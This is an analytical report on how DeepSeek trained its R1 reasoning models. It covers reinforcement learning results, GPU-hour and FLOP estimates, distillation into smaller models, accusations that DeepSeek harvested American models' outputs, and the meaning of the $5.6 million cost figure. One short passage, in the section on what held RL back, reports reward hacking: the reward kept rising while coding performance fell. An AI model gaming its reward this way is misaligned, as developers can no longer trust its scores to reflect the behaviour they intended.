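R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. The peer-reviewed version in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports the same rise.

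Most of the improvement came on hard problems. On MATH, a test with five levels of difficulty, R1-Zero soon reached 90 to 95 per cent accuracy on the three easiest levels. Its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 per cent over the whole run.

The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though DeepSeek did not reward length. Words used in checking or reconsidering an answer, such as "verify" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent only after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped. Some of the late improvement therefore came from letting the model write more, which also means that every later answer takes more compute.

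R1-Zero was hard to use. It mixed Chinese and English within one chain of reasoning, and it did poorly on writing and open-ended questions.

### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek built R1 to fix these faults, and tested a checkpoint after each stage:

1. **Cold start.** SFT of V3's base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. DeepSeek took correct R1-Zero answers and had human annotators and V3 rewrite them. The result was Dev1.
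2. **Reasoning RL.** The same method as for R1-Zero, with an added reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding scores. The result was Dev2.
3. **Second SFT.** DeepSeek had the RL-trained model answer many questions several times and kept the correct answers, about 600,000 in all. It added 200,000 other examples, such as writing and factual questions, and trained V3's base model afresh on the whole set. The result was Dev3.
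4. **General RL.** Another 1,700 steps of RL, with general questions and learned reward models in the last 400. The result was R1.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
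| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Dev1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME, presumably because a few thousand examples can teach a style of reasoning without much of the skill. Reasoning RL recovered 15 of those points and hardly changed instruction following. The second round of SFT helped most with code editing, for which DeepSeek had added software engineering examples.

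The final stage had its largest effect on AlpacaEval, where another model judges which answer is better. The score on ArenaHard, a similar test, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. These gains warrant some caution because DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on V3's judgements, collected with ArenaHard's prompt format. The paper calls the final stage's improvement in code and mathematics marginal, which is true of AIME, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in any earlier stage.

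R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and 4.3 points lower on GPQA. The hours DeepSeek used after R1-Zero mostly made the model's answers more readable and the model useful for a wider range of tasks.

We can roughly divide R1's own 41,000 GPU-hours among its training stages. R1-Zero took 9.7 GPU-hours per step, and at that rate the 1,700 steps of the final stage would take about 16,600. Two or three passes through the 4.3 billion tokens of the second SFT set would take about 2,000 GPU-hours at V3's pretraining speed. That leaves around 22,000 for reasoning RL, or about 2,300 steps, far fewer than R1-Zero's 10,400. R1 needed less reasoning RL partly because it learned from answers that earlier RL runs had produced.

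### Tokens, FLOP and waiting chips

R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of 512 answers make 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek shows their average length only as a curve, but other averages in the paper give an idea of the range. The examples in the second SFT set average 5,355 tokens, while R1 used 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on competition mathematics from 2024. Epoch AI read an average of about 4,000 off the curve in the paper's first version. R1-Zero therefore probably generated between 21 and 47 billion tokens. The middle figure of 5,355 gives 28.5 billion, and at 10 FLOP per active parameter per token:

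10 × 37 billion × 28.5 billion ≈ 1.05 × 10²² FLOP

| | V3 pretraining | R1-Zero | R1-Zero as a share of V3 pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 28.5 billion | 0.2% |
| FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.05 × 10²² | 0.3% |
| GPU-hours | 2,664,000 | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| FLOP per second per chip | 343 trillion | 29 trillion | 8% |

R1-Zero's RL looks about 12 times as large when measured in GPU-hours as it does in FLOP. Its chips ran at about 3 per cent of their 16-bit peak, or 2 to 5 per cent across the range of answer lengths. Allowing for V3's unusually heavy attention arithmetic during generation would add about a fifth to the FLOP, which would still leave utilisation low. Answers would have had to average over 18,000 tokens for utilisation to reach 10 per cent, and R1 writes answers that long only on the hardest competition problems.

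The number of answers is uncertain. The paper says that the 10,400 steps made 1.6 passes through the questions, which implies a pool of 208,000, but it lists only 80,000 to 90,000 reasoning questions. R1-Zero may have used a larger pool than R1. If instead the smaller pool and the 1.6 passes are both right, R1-Zero generated fewer than half as many answers as the larger pool implies, and utilisation was even lower.

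Producing text one token at a time is slow on any chip, and in R1-Zero's training, chips that finished their answers early also had little to do until the longest answers were done. DeepSeek generated the answers in 650 rounds of 8,192, and a round took 18 minutes on average, including the training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek served R1 to customers at 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. DeepSeek shortened the wait with V3's extra layer for predicting a second token, which lets the model draft a token ahead and then check it. The software also had to move models out of the chips' memory after each phase and load others.

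Creating the SFT data gives some idea of how much compute this takes. It needed no training between rounds, and DeepSeek got about 4 billion tokens of usable reasoning from 5,000 GPU-hours. That is roughly two or three times as many tokens per GPU-hour as in R1-Zero's training, even without counting the answers DeepSeek threw away.

### Estimates made before the disclosure

Soon after R1's release, Epoch AI estimated that its main RL run took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, or 500,000 GPU-hours at $2 each. It arrived at about 2 trillion tokens by multiplying 8,000 steps by 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer. Epoch AI took the batch sizes from an earlier DeepSeek paper and called them the biggest source of uncertainty. R1-Zero used 512 answers per step, not the 65,536 that Epoch AI had assumed.

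Epoch AI's estimate was therefore 35 to 80 times too high in FLOP, but only about five times too high in GPU-hours. Epoch AI had also assumed that RL would use the chips about as well as pretraining did, which lowered its estimate of GPU-hours and offset much of the first error. The disclosed hours suggest utilisation of 5 per cent or less, which Epoch AI had thought unrealistic. This utilisation fits the range in Denain and Wu's appendix better than the higher range in their main text.

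The mistake spread to estimates of other models. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated that R1's RL used about 20 per cent as much compute as V3's pretraining, and suggested using that figure as a baseline for OpenAI's o1. The corrected share is well under 1 per cent in FLOP, or 5.5 per cent in GPU-hours if everything in R1's cost table is counted.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American laboratory Anthropic, came closer without a calculation. In January 2025 he wrote that every company was still spending little on RL, and that raising this spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. BGR quoted him as saying that R1 was "probably very cheap" to produce once V3 existed. At $2 each, the GPU hours DeepSeek disclosed come to a total within his range.

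### Which abilities RL improved

V3 and R1 share a base model, so most of the difference between them comes from post-training. Comparing R1 with o1-1217, OpenAI's 17 December 2024 version of o1, shows how far R1 had caught up with the leader.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1-1217 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces rating | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
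| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek tested its own models but took o1's scores from official reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. OpenAI (2024) lists the same o1 scores that DeepSeek used for AIME, GPQA, MMLU and SWE-bench, but a lower one for SimpleQA, 42.6, which would put R1 12.5 points behind o1 instead of 16.9.

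R1's lead of 0.6 points over o1 on AIME is too small to be meaningful. On a 2025 AIME paper, which neither R1 nor o1 could have seen in training, R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, o1 solved 12.0 and V3 solved 3.3. R1's mathematical ability was therefore real and close to o1's.

R1's gap with o1 on GPQA probably doesn't show a limit of RL, because R1-Zero matched o1 with a score of 75.8. R1 lost those points somewhere in its later pipeline, perhaps because its reasoning RL was much shorter than R1-Zero's.

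SimpleQA, by contrast, tests recall of obscure facts, and a model that never learned a fact can't work it out by reasoning for longer. RL did help a little, raising the score from 20.1 for V3's base model to 30.3 for R1-Zero. But GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, scored 38.2, well above R1. On a Chinese version of the test, R1 scored 63.7, below V3's 68.0.

OpenAI's own models show the same split between reasoning and recall. Between o1-preview and o1-1217, the AIME score rose from 42.0 to 79.2, while SimpleQA moved from 42.4 to 42.6. The smaller o1-mini scored 63.6 on AIME and only 7.0 on SimpleQA. RL seems to improve performance on problems that take many steps and have checkable answers. Factual knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, and probably from having more parameters. If so, DeepSeek could catch up with o1 in mathematics using little compute, but catching up on SimpleQA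 would have required a larger or longer pretraining run.

### What held RL back

A shortage of chips doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's small RL budget. Training R1-Zero and R1 took less than 12 days in total, on a quarter as many chips as the V3 cluster had. More chips would also have helped RL less than pretraining, because each round of RL has to wait for the model to finish its longest answer.

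One obstacle was the time needed to score answers. Checking a change to a large program can mean running its whole test suite, so DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering. R1 beat V3 by only 7 points on SWE-bench and 4 on Aider-Polyglot, compared with 41 on AIME.

Another was reward hacking, in which the model learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted. When DeepSeek trained with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek therefore used learned rewards only for the last 400 steps. It relied mainly on SFT for tasks such as writing, which no simple program can grade.

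RL also needs a capable base model. In early trials with a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, DeepSeek saw no meaningful progress on AIME, and the answers grew longer but became repetitive. RL began to work on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek concluded that model size matters, but its results suggest that pretraining data matters too. RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, while Alibaba's post-trained version scored 7.9 per cent.

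The cost table leaves out these trials and the two methods DeepSeek tried and gave up, which were rewarding individual steps of reasoning and searching through a tree of partial answers. The paper also mentions preparatory experiments on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model, but doesn't report their GPU hours.

Those experiments may have been large. DeepSeek reports an RL run on a dense 32-billion-parameter model, possibly the one used in those experiments, that lasted over 10,000 steps with 512 answers per step. The model has nearly as many active parameters as V3, so the run would have needed about 85 per cent of R1-Zero's FLOP if its answers were as long. An A100 has less than a third of an H800's arithmetic speed, so at equal utilisation such a run would have taken around 270,000 A100-hours, nearly twice the total GPU-hours in the R1 table.

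## Distillation: moving R1's reasoning into other models

The RL behind R1 produced worked solutions as well as a model. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones and could use them for distillation, which copies the skill to any other model with some fine-tuning and without repeating the RL.

DeepSeek distilled reasoning from the R1 series into V3 and into six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have also accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of American models. The amount of compute a distilled model requires depends on how much of its teacher's compute we include.

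### From an early R1 into V3

V3 came out three and a half weeks before R1, but DeepSeek already had an earlier R1-series model for V3 to learn from. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls it only "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model" and doesn't name its base. DeepSeek had got RL to work on a 230-billion-parameter V2-generation model, so that model is a plausible base.

This teacher's answers were accurate but long, badly formatted and prone to overthinking, while DeepSeek wanted V3 to answer concisely. It therefore put a specialist model between teacher and student in each field, such as code or mathematics. (DeepSeek calls these "expert models", but they are whole models, unrelated to the experts inside V3's layers.)

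1. For each problem, DeepSeek prepared two examples. One paired the problem with its original short answer. The other paired it with the R1 model's answer and began with an instruction to reflect and check the work.
2. It trained the specialist on such examples with SFT, then with hundreds of steps of RL. During RL the specialist sampled its words more randomly than usual, which produced answers that mixed the two styles. It learned to use R1's habits of checking even without the instruction.
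3. The specialist then generated answers, and DeepSeek selected the best for V3's SFT set.

For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, V2.5 wrote the answers and human annotators checked them.

DeepSeek measured the effect on V2.5 rather than V3. It trained one version on short worked answers and another on the specialists' answers, then compared them on LiveCodeBench, a test of competition programming, and MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems.

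| V2.5 trained on | LiveCodeBench | Average length | MATH-500 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 31.1 | 718 | 74.6 | 769 |
| Specialists' answers | 37.4 | 783 | 83.2 | 1,510 |

The mathematics score rose by 8.6 points, but the answers nearly doubled in length, so each takes about twice as much compute to generate. Some of the gain may come from the extra length. The coding gain of 6.3 points is harder to explain by length, because those answers grew by only 9 per cent. DeepSeek adjusted the settings for V3 to balance accuracy against length.

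DeepSeek also credits distillation for V3's lead in mathematics over other models that don't reason at length. V3 scored 90.2 on MATH-500, compared with 80.0 for Qwen2.5 72B. But V3 also had a different base model from Qwen's, so the V2.5 test is better evidence of distillation's effect.

V3's 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training exclude the teacher's compute and probably the specialists' too. If DeepSeek had trained three specialists for 300 steps each, at R1-Zero's rate of 9.7 GPU-hours per step, the specialists alone would have used 8,700 GPU-hours. Training would have used less if the answers were shorter or the models smaller.

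Leaving out the teacher's compute distorts the split between V3's training stages far more than it distorts the total. If the teacher used 147,000 GPU-hours, the total in R1's later cost table, including it would make post-training 30 times as large as reported and raise its share of V3's compute from 0.2 to about 5 per cent. V3's total compute would rise by only about 5 per cent.

### From R1's training data into six smaller models

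DeepSeek trained the six smaller models on the 800,000 examples from the second SFT stage of R1's training. Dev2, the checkpoint after the first stage of RL, generated the reasoning answers. The smaller models were therefore never trained on output from the finished R1, although DeepSeek describes the examples as R1's output.

Dev3 is in effect a seventh student, since DeepSeek made it by training V3's base model on the same examples, also for two to three passes. The scores, all from *DeepSeek-R1*, show how seven different starting models performed after training on those examples.

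| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
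| V3 base (Dev3) | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 1746 |
| The teacher (Dev2) | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 1687 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

Qwen 32B came within 1.4 points of its teacher on AIME and matched it on Codeforces. Dev3 beat the teacher on AIME by 4 points. A student model can match or beat its teacher because DeepSeek discarded the teacher's wrong answers, so the training examples were better than the teacher's average output.

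Scientific knowledge transferred less well. On GPQA, Qwen 32B was still 8.6 points behind R1. The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o on AIME but scored far below it on GPQA. This fits the earlier comparison of R1 with o1, where factual recall seemed to depend on pretraining and model size. The students' pretraining mattered for mathematics too. Qwen 14B scored about as well on AIME as Llama 70B, which has five times as many parameters.

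DeepSeek gave the students no RL of their own, though it expected that RL would improve them substantially.

The 804,745 examples average 5,355 tokens, which makes 4.3 billion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter student, one pass takes:

6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Fine-tuning the student for two to three passes over the data takes 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. R1-Zero's RL took about 1.05 × 10²² FLOP, or four to six times as much. The difference in GPU-hours is much larger because fine-tuning can run at about the speed of pretraining, while R1-Zero's RL ran far more slowly. At V3's pretraining speed, the student would need 1,300 to 2,000 GPU-hours, while R1-Zero took 101,000, or 50 to 75 times as many.

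The six students have about 132 billion parameters in total, so the same method gives an estimate of 5,500 to 8,300 GPU-hours for training all of them. R1's cost table doesn't include them.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation on the same model

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could reach the same level if trained directly with RL. It trained the Qwen2.5 32B base model for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science questions. The method was nearly the same as for R1-Zero, but the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was a third lower, and the maximum answer length stayed at 32,768 tokens.

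The table compares the result with the distilled version of the same base model and with QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of that size. The second column gives the score when only the most common of 64 answers to each problem is graded.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME, most common of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 60.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
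| Qwen 32B with RL | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B distilled | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

RL raised the model to QwQ's level, but the distilled model beat the RL model on every test, by 25.6 points on AIME. The RL model scored lower with 64 attempts at each AIME problem than the distilled model did with one.

DeepSeek concluded that distilling a stronger model into a smaller one works very well, while RL on the small model takes enormous compute and may still not perform as well. It also concluded that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

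The experiment supports the first conclusion well, though it was a single comparison and the two models trained on different sets of questions. DeepSeek didn't try distillation followed by RL on this model.

The second conclusion is a forecast that these scores can't test directly. There is some evidence for the narrower claim that going well beyond a teacher takes a better base model and more RL. With almost the same method, R1-Zero reached 77.9 on AIME and Qwen 32B only 47.0. The two have similar numbers of active parameters, so most of that difference probably comes from V3's much larger total size and its pretraining. After Dev3 had learned all it could from the examples, a further stage of RL raised its Codeforces rating from 1746 to R1's 2029, which none of the six students came near.

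### How many students make a teacher worthwhile

DeepSeek doesn't give the GPU-hours for RL on Qwen 32B. If the Qwen model's answers were as long as R1-Zero's and the chips were equally busy, the run would have taken about 84,000 H800 GPU-hours. The total compute for the distilled model depends on what we include, so each row below adds one item to the row above it.

| What the total includes | GPU-hours for one 32B student |
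|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, at three passes | 2,000 |
| Creating the examples | 7,000 |
| The RL behind the teacher | 130,000 |
| Pretraining and context extension of V3's base | 2.9 million |
| Alibaba's pretraining of Qwen 32B | 5.7 million |

The third row uses R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours and the earlier estimate of 22,000 for R1's reasoning RL. The last row assumes V3's pretraining speed and 18 trillion training tokens, the figure DeepSeek gives for Qwen2.5.

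Distilling one student takes about one and a half times as many GPU-hours as training it directly with RL, if the teacher's RL is included. For two students of this size, distillation takes fewer GPU-hours, about 132,000 against 168,000. Distilling all six would take about 136,000, while training them with RL at the same rate per parameter would take around 350,000 and might not work on the smallest models.

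If we also count V3's pretraining, DeepSeek would need to train 36 students of this size for distillation to match the compute of running RL on each. But it would have pretrained V3 anyway, so counting all of that compute against the students makes little sense. Alibaba's pretraining doesn't affect the choice between RL and distillation, because both start from the same Qwen model, but it accounts for nearly all the compute used to train the student itself. Alibaba used about as much to pretrain Qwen 32B as DeepSeek used for V3, and DeepSeek's fine-tuning added less than a thousandth of that.

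### Compute borrowed from other companies' models

The dispute over distillation concerns closed models, whose owners sell access to the outputs but restrict how customers may use them. Nobody disputes that DeepSeek could build on Alibaba's and Meta's models, because both companies publish the weights.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3's base model was pretrained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. The paper adds that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have acquired knowledge from those models indirectly. DeepSeek said it did not intentionally add OpenAI-generated data during the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining. Any laboratory that collects text from the web will pick up some of the same answers.

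That statement covers only pretraining. According to its two papers, DeepSeek generated synthetic answers for post-training with its own models: the early R1, V2.5, V3, R1-Zero and R1's intermediate versions.

Soon after R1's release in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to the policy journal Just Security.

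The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek. Some prompts had Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would provide examples for SFT. Others had it grade answers against a set of criteria, which would provide scores for RL. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. ThePrint reported that Anthropic named DeepSeek again in September 2026, among seven Chinese laboratories. That report covers activity Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, long after the first V3 and R1 were released.

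*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. China's commerce ministry replied that the allegations were groundless and that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). The ministry's reply doesn't settle whether DeepSeek's figure should include the cost of that data.

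Most of the models the agencies list as teachers came out too late to help train the V3 of December 2024, the version the $5.6 million covers. At least eight of the 12, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were released after R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time.

The cost of the outputs would also change the $5.6 million figure very little. If the 150,000 exchanges averaged as many tokens as the examples in R1's SFT set, they would total about 800 million tokens and cost about $12,000 at an assumed $15 per million. Even 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000, less than 3 per cent of the $5.6 million.

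A small number of good examples can still improve a model a lot. In R1's cold start, a few thousand were enough to raise V3's base model from about 16 per cent on AIME to 59. A lab that trains on answers from another lab's model benefits from the training and research behind them, which their price per token doesn't measure.

Whether to count the teacher's training therefore depends on the purpose of the total. Suppose a leader trains a model with 100 units of compute, and a follower nearly matches it using 10 units and some of the leader's outputs. The leader used 10 times as much compute. Adding the leader's 100 units to the follower's total would bring it to 110, wrongly suggesting that the follower has more chips than the leader. To measure the gap in resources, we should add only the tokens the follower bought to its own compute.

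But if we want to know whether 10 units would have been enough without a leader to learn from, the teacher's compute should appear as a separate item, because the follower didn't supply it and couldn't have managed without it. Anthropic makes a similar point about export controls, arguing that people mistake progress based on American models for proof that innovation can get around a shortage of chips.

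Other companies' models probably contributed little to R1's mathematical ability. R1-Zero had no example answers to imitate, and V3's training text ended in July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning had also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before o1, so its training text could not have included a reasoning model's output.

Writing, legal work and answering questions are harder to judge. The agencies list all three among the skills that DeepSeek took from American models, and DeepSeek relied more on example answers for such work than for mathematics. If closed American models helped to train the first V3 and R1, they probably helped most with tasks like these.

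## The 5.6 million dollar figure: what it covers and what it omits

DeepSeek arrived at $5.576 million by multiplying V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours by $2, the rent it assumed for one H800 for an hour. Pretraining accounts for $5.328 million, context extension for $238,000 and post-training for $10,000. DeepSeek wrote in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that the figure covers only V3's official training, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to measure its effect.)

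DeepSeek used the same method for R1. *DeepSeek-R1*, published in Nature in September 2025, prices the 147,000 GPU-hours in R1's cost table at $294,000, which excludes the base model, V3. Adding V3's cost brings the total for the final runs behind R1 to about $5.87 million.

Some press coverage made this clear, including The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* also adds "$6 million or so" for the base model in its text, but its subtitle gives $300,000 as the cost of making R1.

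### Renting and owning the chips

V3's GPU-hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million at the $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour that Epoch AI uses in its estimates. But DeepSeek apparently paid no rent. It refers to "our cluster", and SemiAnalysis reported that the company mostly runs its own data centres.

Buying the cluster cost far more than $5.6 million. Nathan Lambert's *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, written for Interconnects soon after V3's release, put the price of an H100 at about $30,000. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, before servers and networking.

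V3 used those chips for only 57 days, though, so most of the purchase price should be attributed to other work. If servers and networking bring the price to $45,000 per chip and the cluster lasts four years, each chip costs $1.28 per hour to own. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, operating DeepSeek's clusters costs about 59 per cent of the purchase price of the servers. If that covers the same four years, it adds $0.76 per hour, for a total of $2.04.

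The assumed rent of $2 is therefore close to the cost of owning a cluster that is always busy. If the chips sat idle half the time, each useful hour would cost twice as much and V3's final run would come to about $11 million.

### How people read the number in January 2025

The figure had been public for a month before it caused alarm. The software developer Simon Willison considered it the most interesting detail of the V3 report and concluded that it was now possible to train a model near the 2024 frontier for under $6 million.

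R1 came out on 20 January, and the following weekend DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent. According to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, this was the largest one-day loss of market value for any company in US history, and more than double the previous record of $279 billion, which Nvidia had also set. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor wrote that investors feared spending on GPUs had peaked, but the analysts recommended buying the shares because they expected progress in AI to increase the demand for compute.

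The $5.6 million figure can't explain the fall by itself, since it was already public in December. But it suggested that a few million dollars were enough to build a leading model, which made plausible the fear that the big technology companies had ordered too many chips.

The figure's meaning also changed as news outlets repeated it. NBC DFW reported that V3 had cost less than $6 million "to build", which suggests a total cost. *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025) applied the figure to R1, for which DeepSeek had not yet published any cost, and put it at 3 to 5 per cent of o1's reported cost to OpenAI.

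### Three different claims

People have used the figure to support three claims: that V3's final run cost about $5.6 million, that a rival could train an equally good model for that sum, and that DeepSeek spent no more than that.

The claim about the final run holds up well. The model's size and token count imply roughly the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported, as the section on V3 showed. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made a similar check on the day of the crash and thought the doubters bore the burden of proof.

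Whether a rival could repeat the run for $5.6 million depends on what the rival already has. Gavin Baker, an investor whom McKenna quoted, said it was possible only for a laboratory that had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research and had access to much larger clusters. He gave no calculation for that sum, but some such condition must be right. In its report, DeepSeek published the architecture, the 8-bit scheme and many of the training settings, but not the 14.8 trillion tokens of training text or the full training code. A rival would have had to assemble the text, write the software and find out by trial which details mattered. Lambert thought the cost would be true at face value if DeepSeek released all its data and code. Without them, he expected others to need a few years before they could train a model of V3's quality for about $5.5 million.

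The claim that DeepSeek spent only $5.6 million is false by DeepSeek's own account, because it left its research out of the figure.

### What the figure leaves out

The table below gives rough sizes for the main omissions. Most rest on a single outside estimate. Compute is priced at $2 per GPU-hour unless otherwise noted.

| Item | Rough size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining experiments | $11–22 million | Lambert's estimate of 2 to 4 times the final run |
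| Post-training experiments for V3 | $0.1–1 million | 10 to 100 times the 5,000 GPU-hours reported, the ratio in Lambert's textbook |
| The R1-series teacher for V3 | up to $0.3 million | Assumes it took no more compute than R1's whole cost table |
| Pilot run for R1 on A100s | $0.3 million | The earlier estimate of 270,000 A100-hours, at an assumed $1 each |
| Staff | over $10 million a year | Lambert |
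| Buying the V3 cluster | $92 million | 2,048 chips at the $45,000 assumed above |

Adding these amounts together would count some costs twice. The rent already covers part of the cluster's cost, for example, and the amounts for the pilot run and the teacher may overlap.

Laboratories test most ideas on small models to limit the time they spend on full-size runs that fail. Lambert says thousands of runs on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters are normal. His estimate for V3, which is based on his experience as a researcher rather than on measurement, comes to between 5.6 and 11.2 million GPU-hours, enough to keep a cluster like V3's busy for about four to seven months.

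We can calculate a floor for the cost of experiments from the two largest comparisons described in the section on V3. One compared load-balancing methods over 578 billion tokens, and the other compared 8-bit with 16-bit training over about 0.9 trillion. The models were about V2's size. If they had as many active parameters as V2 (21 billion) and each comparison took two full runs, the two comparisons would have needed 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. At V3's speed, that is about 300,000 GPU-hours, or $600,000, which is twice the total in R1's cost table.

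Failed runs probably added little to the cost of V3's pretraining, which went smoothly. They may have added more to the cost of R1, whose cost table leaves out the unsuccessful trials.

Some research costs do not belong to any one model. SemiAnalysis reported that multi-head latent attention, the method that compresses V3's stored keys and values, took a team several months to develop. DeepSeek first used it in V2, then in V3 and R1, so any division of that cost among the three would be arbitrary.

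The cost of data is the hardest to estimate. DeepSeek had to collect and filter trillions of tokens and pay annotators to write and check examples, but it published no figure for this work. Any outputs it bought from American models were probably cheap, based on the calculation in the section on distillation.

Lambert's figure of $10 million a year for staff looks low, since it comes to about $72,000 for each of the V3 report's 139 technical authors. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had about 150 employees and allegedly offered some candidates over $1.3 million.

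Lambert estimated that the whole company's costs were closer to $500 million a year, with at least hundreds of millions going to compute. He quoted estimates that DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 to 50,000 A100s. Renting H100s with the same total arithmetic speed, at $2 an hour each, would cost between $110 million and $280 million a year. His compute figure is consistent with those chip estimates, but reaching $500 million would require a lot of other spending, and he acknowledged that he knew little about business costs in China. The annual budget also paid for other models and for serving customers, so the $500 million isn't the true cost of V3.

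### How much compute goes to research

OpenAI's spending shows that a large gap between final runs and total research compute is normal. Epoch AI based its estimate for 2024 on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI's accounts spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it to $2 billion, which brought the total for research and development compute to $5 billion. Final runs made up about a tenth of that.

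Most of that tenth is the estimated cost of one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that it was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. This gives a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, with a middle value of around $390 million. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. If spending on research compute was really $1 billion lower, the share of final runs would rise only from 9.6 to 12 per cent.

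The remaining nine-tenths wasn't all experiments. It also includes synthetic data and models that OpenAI trained but never released.

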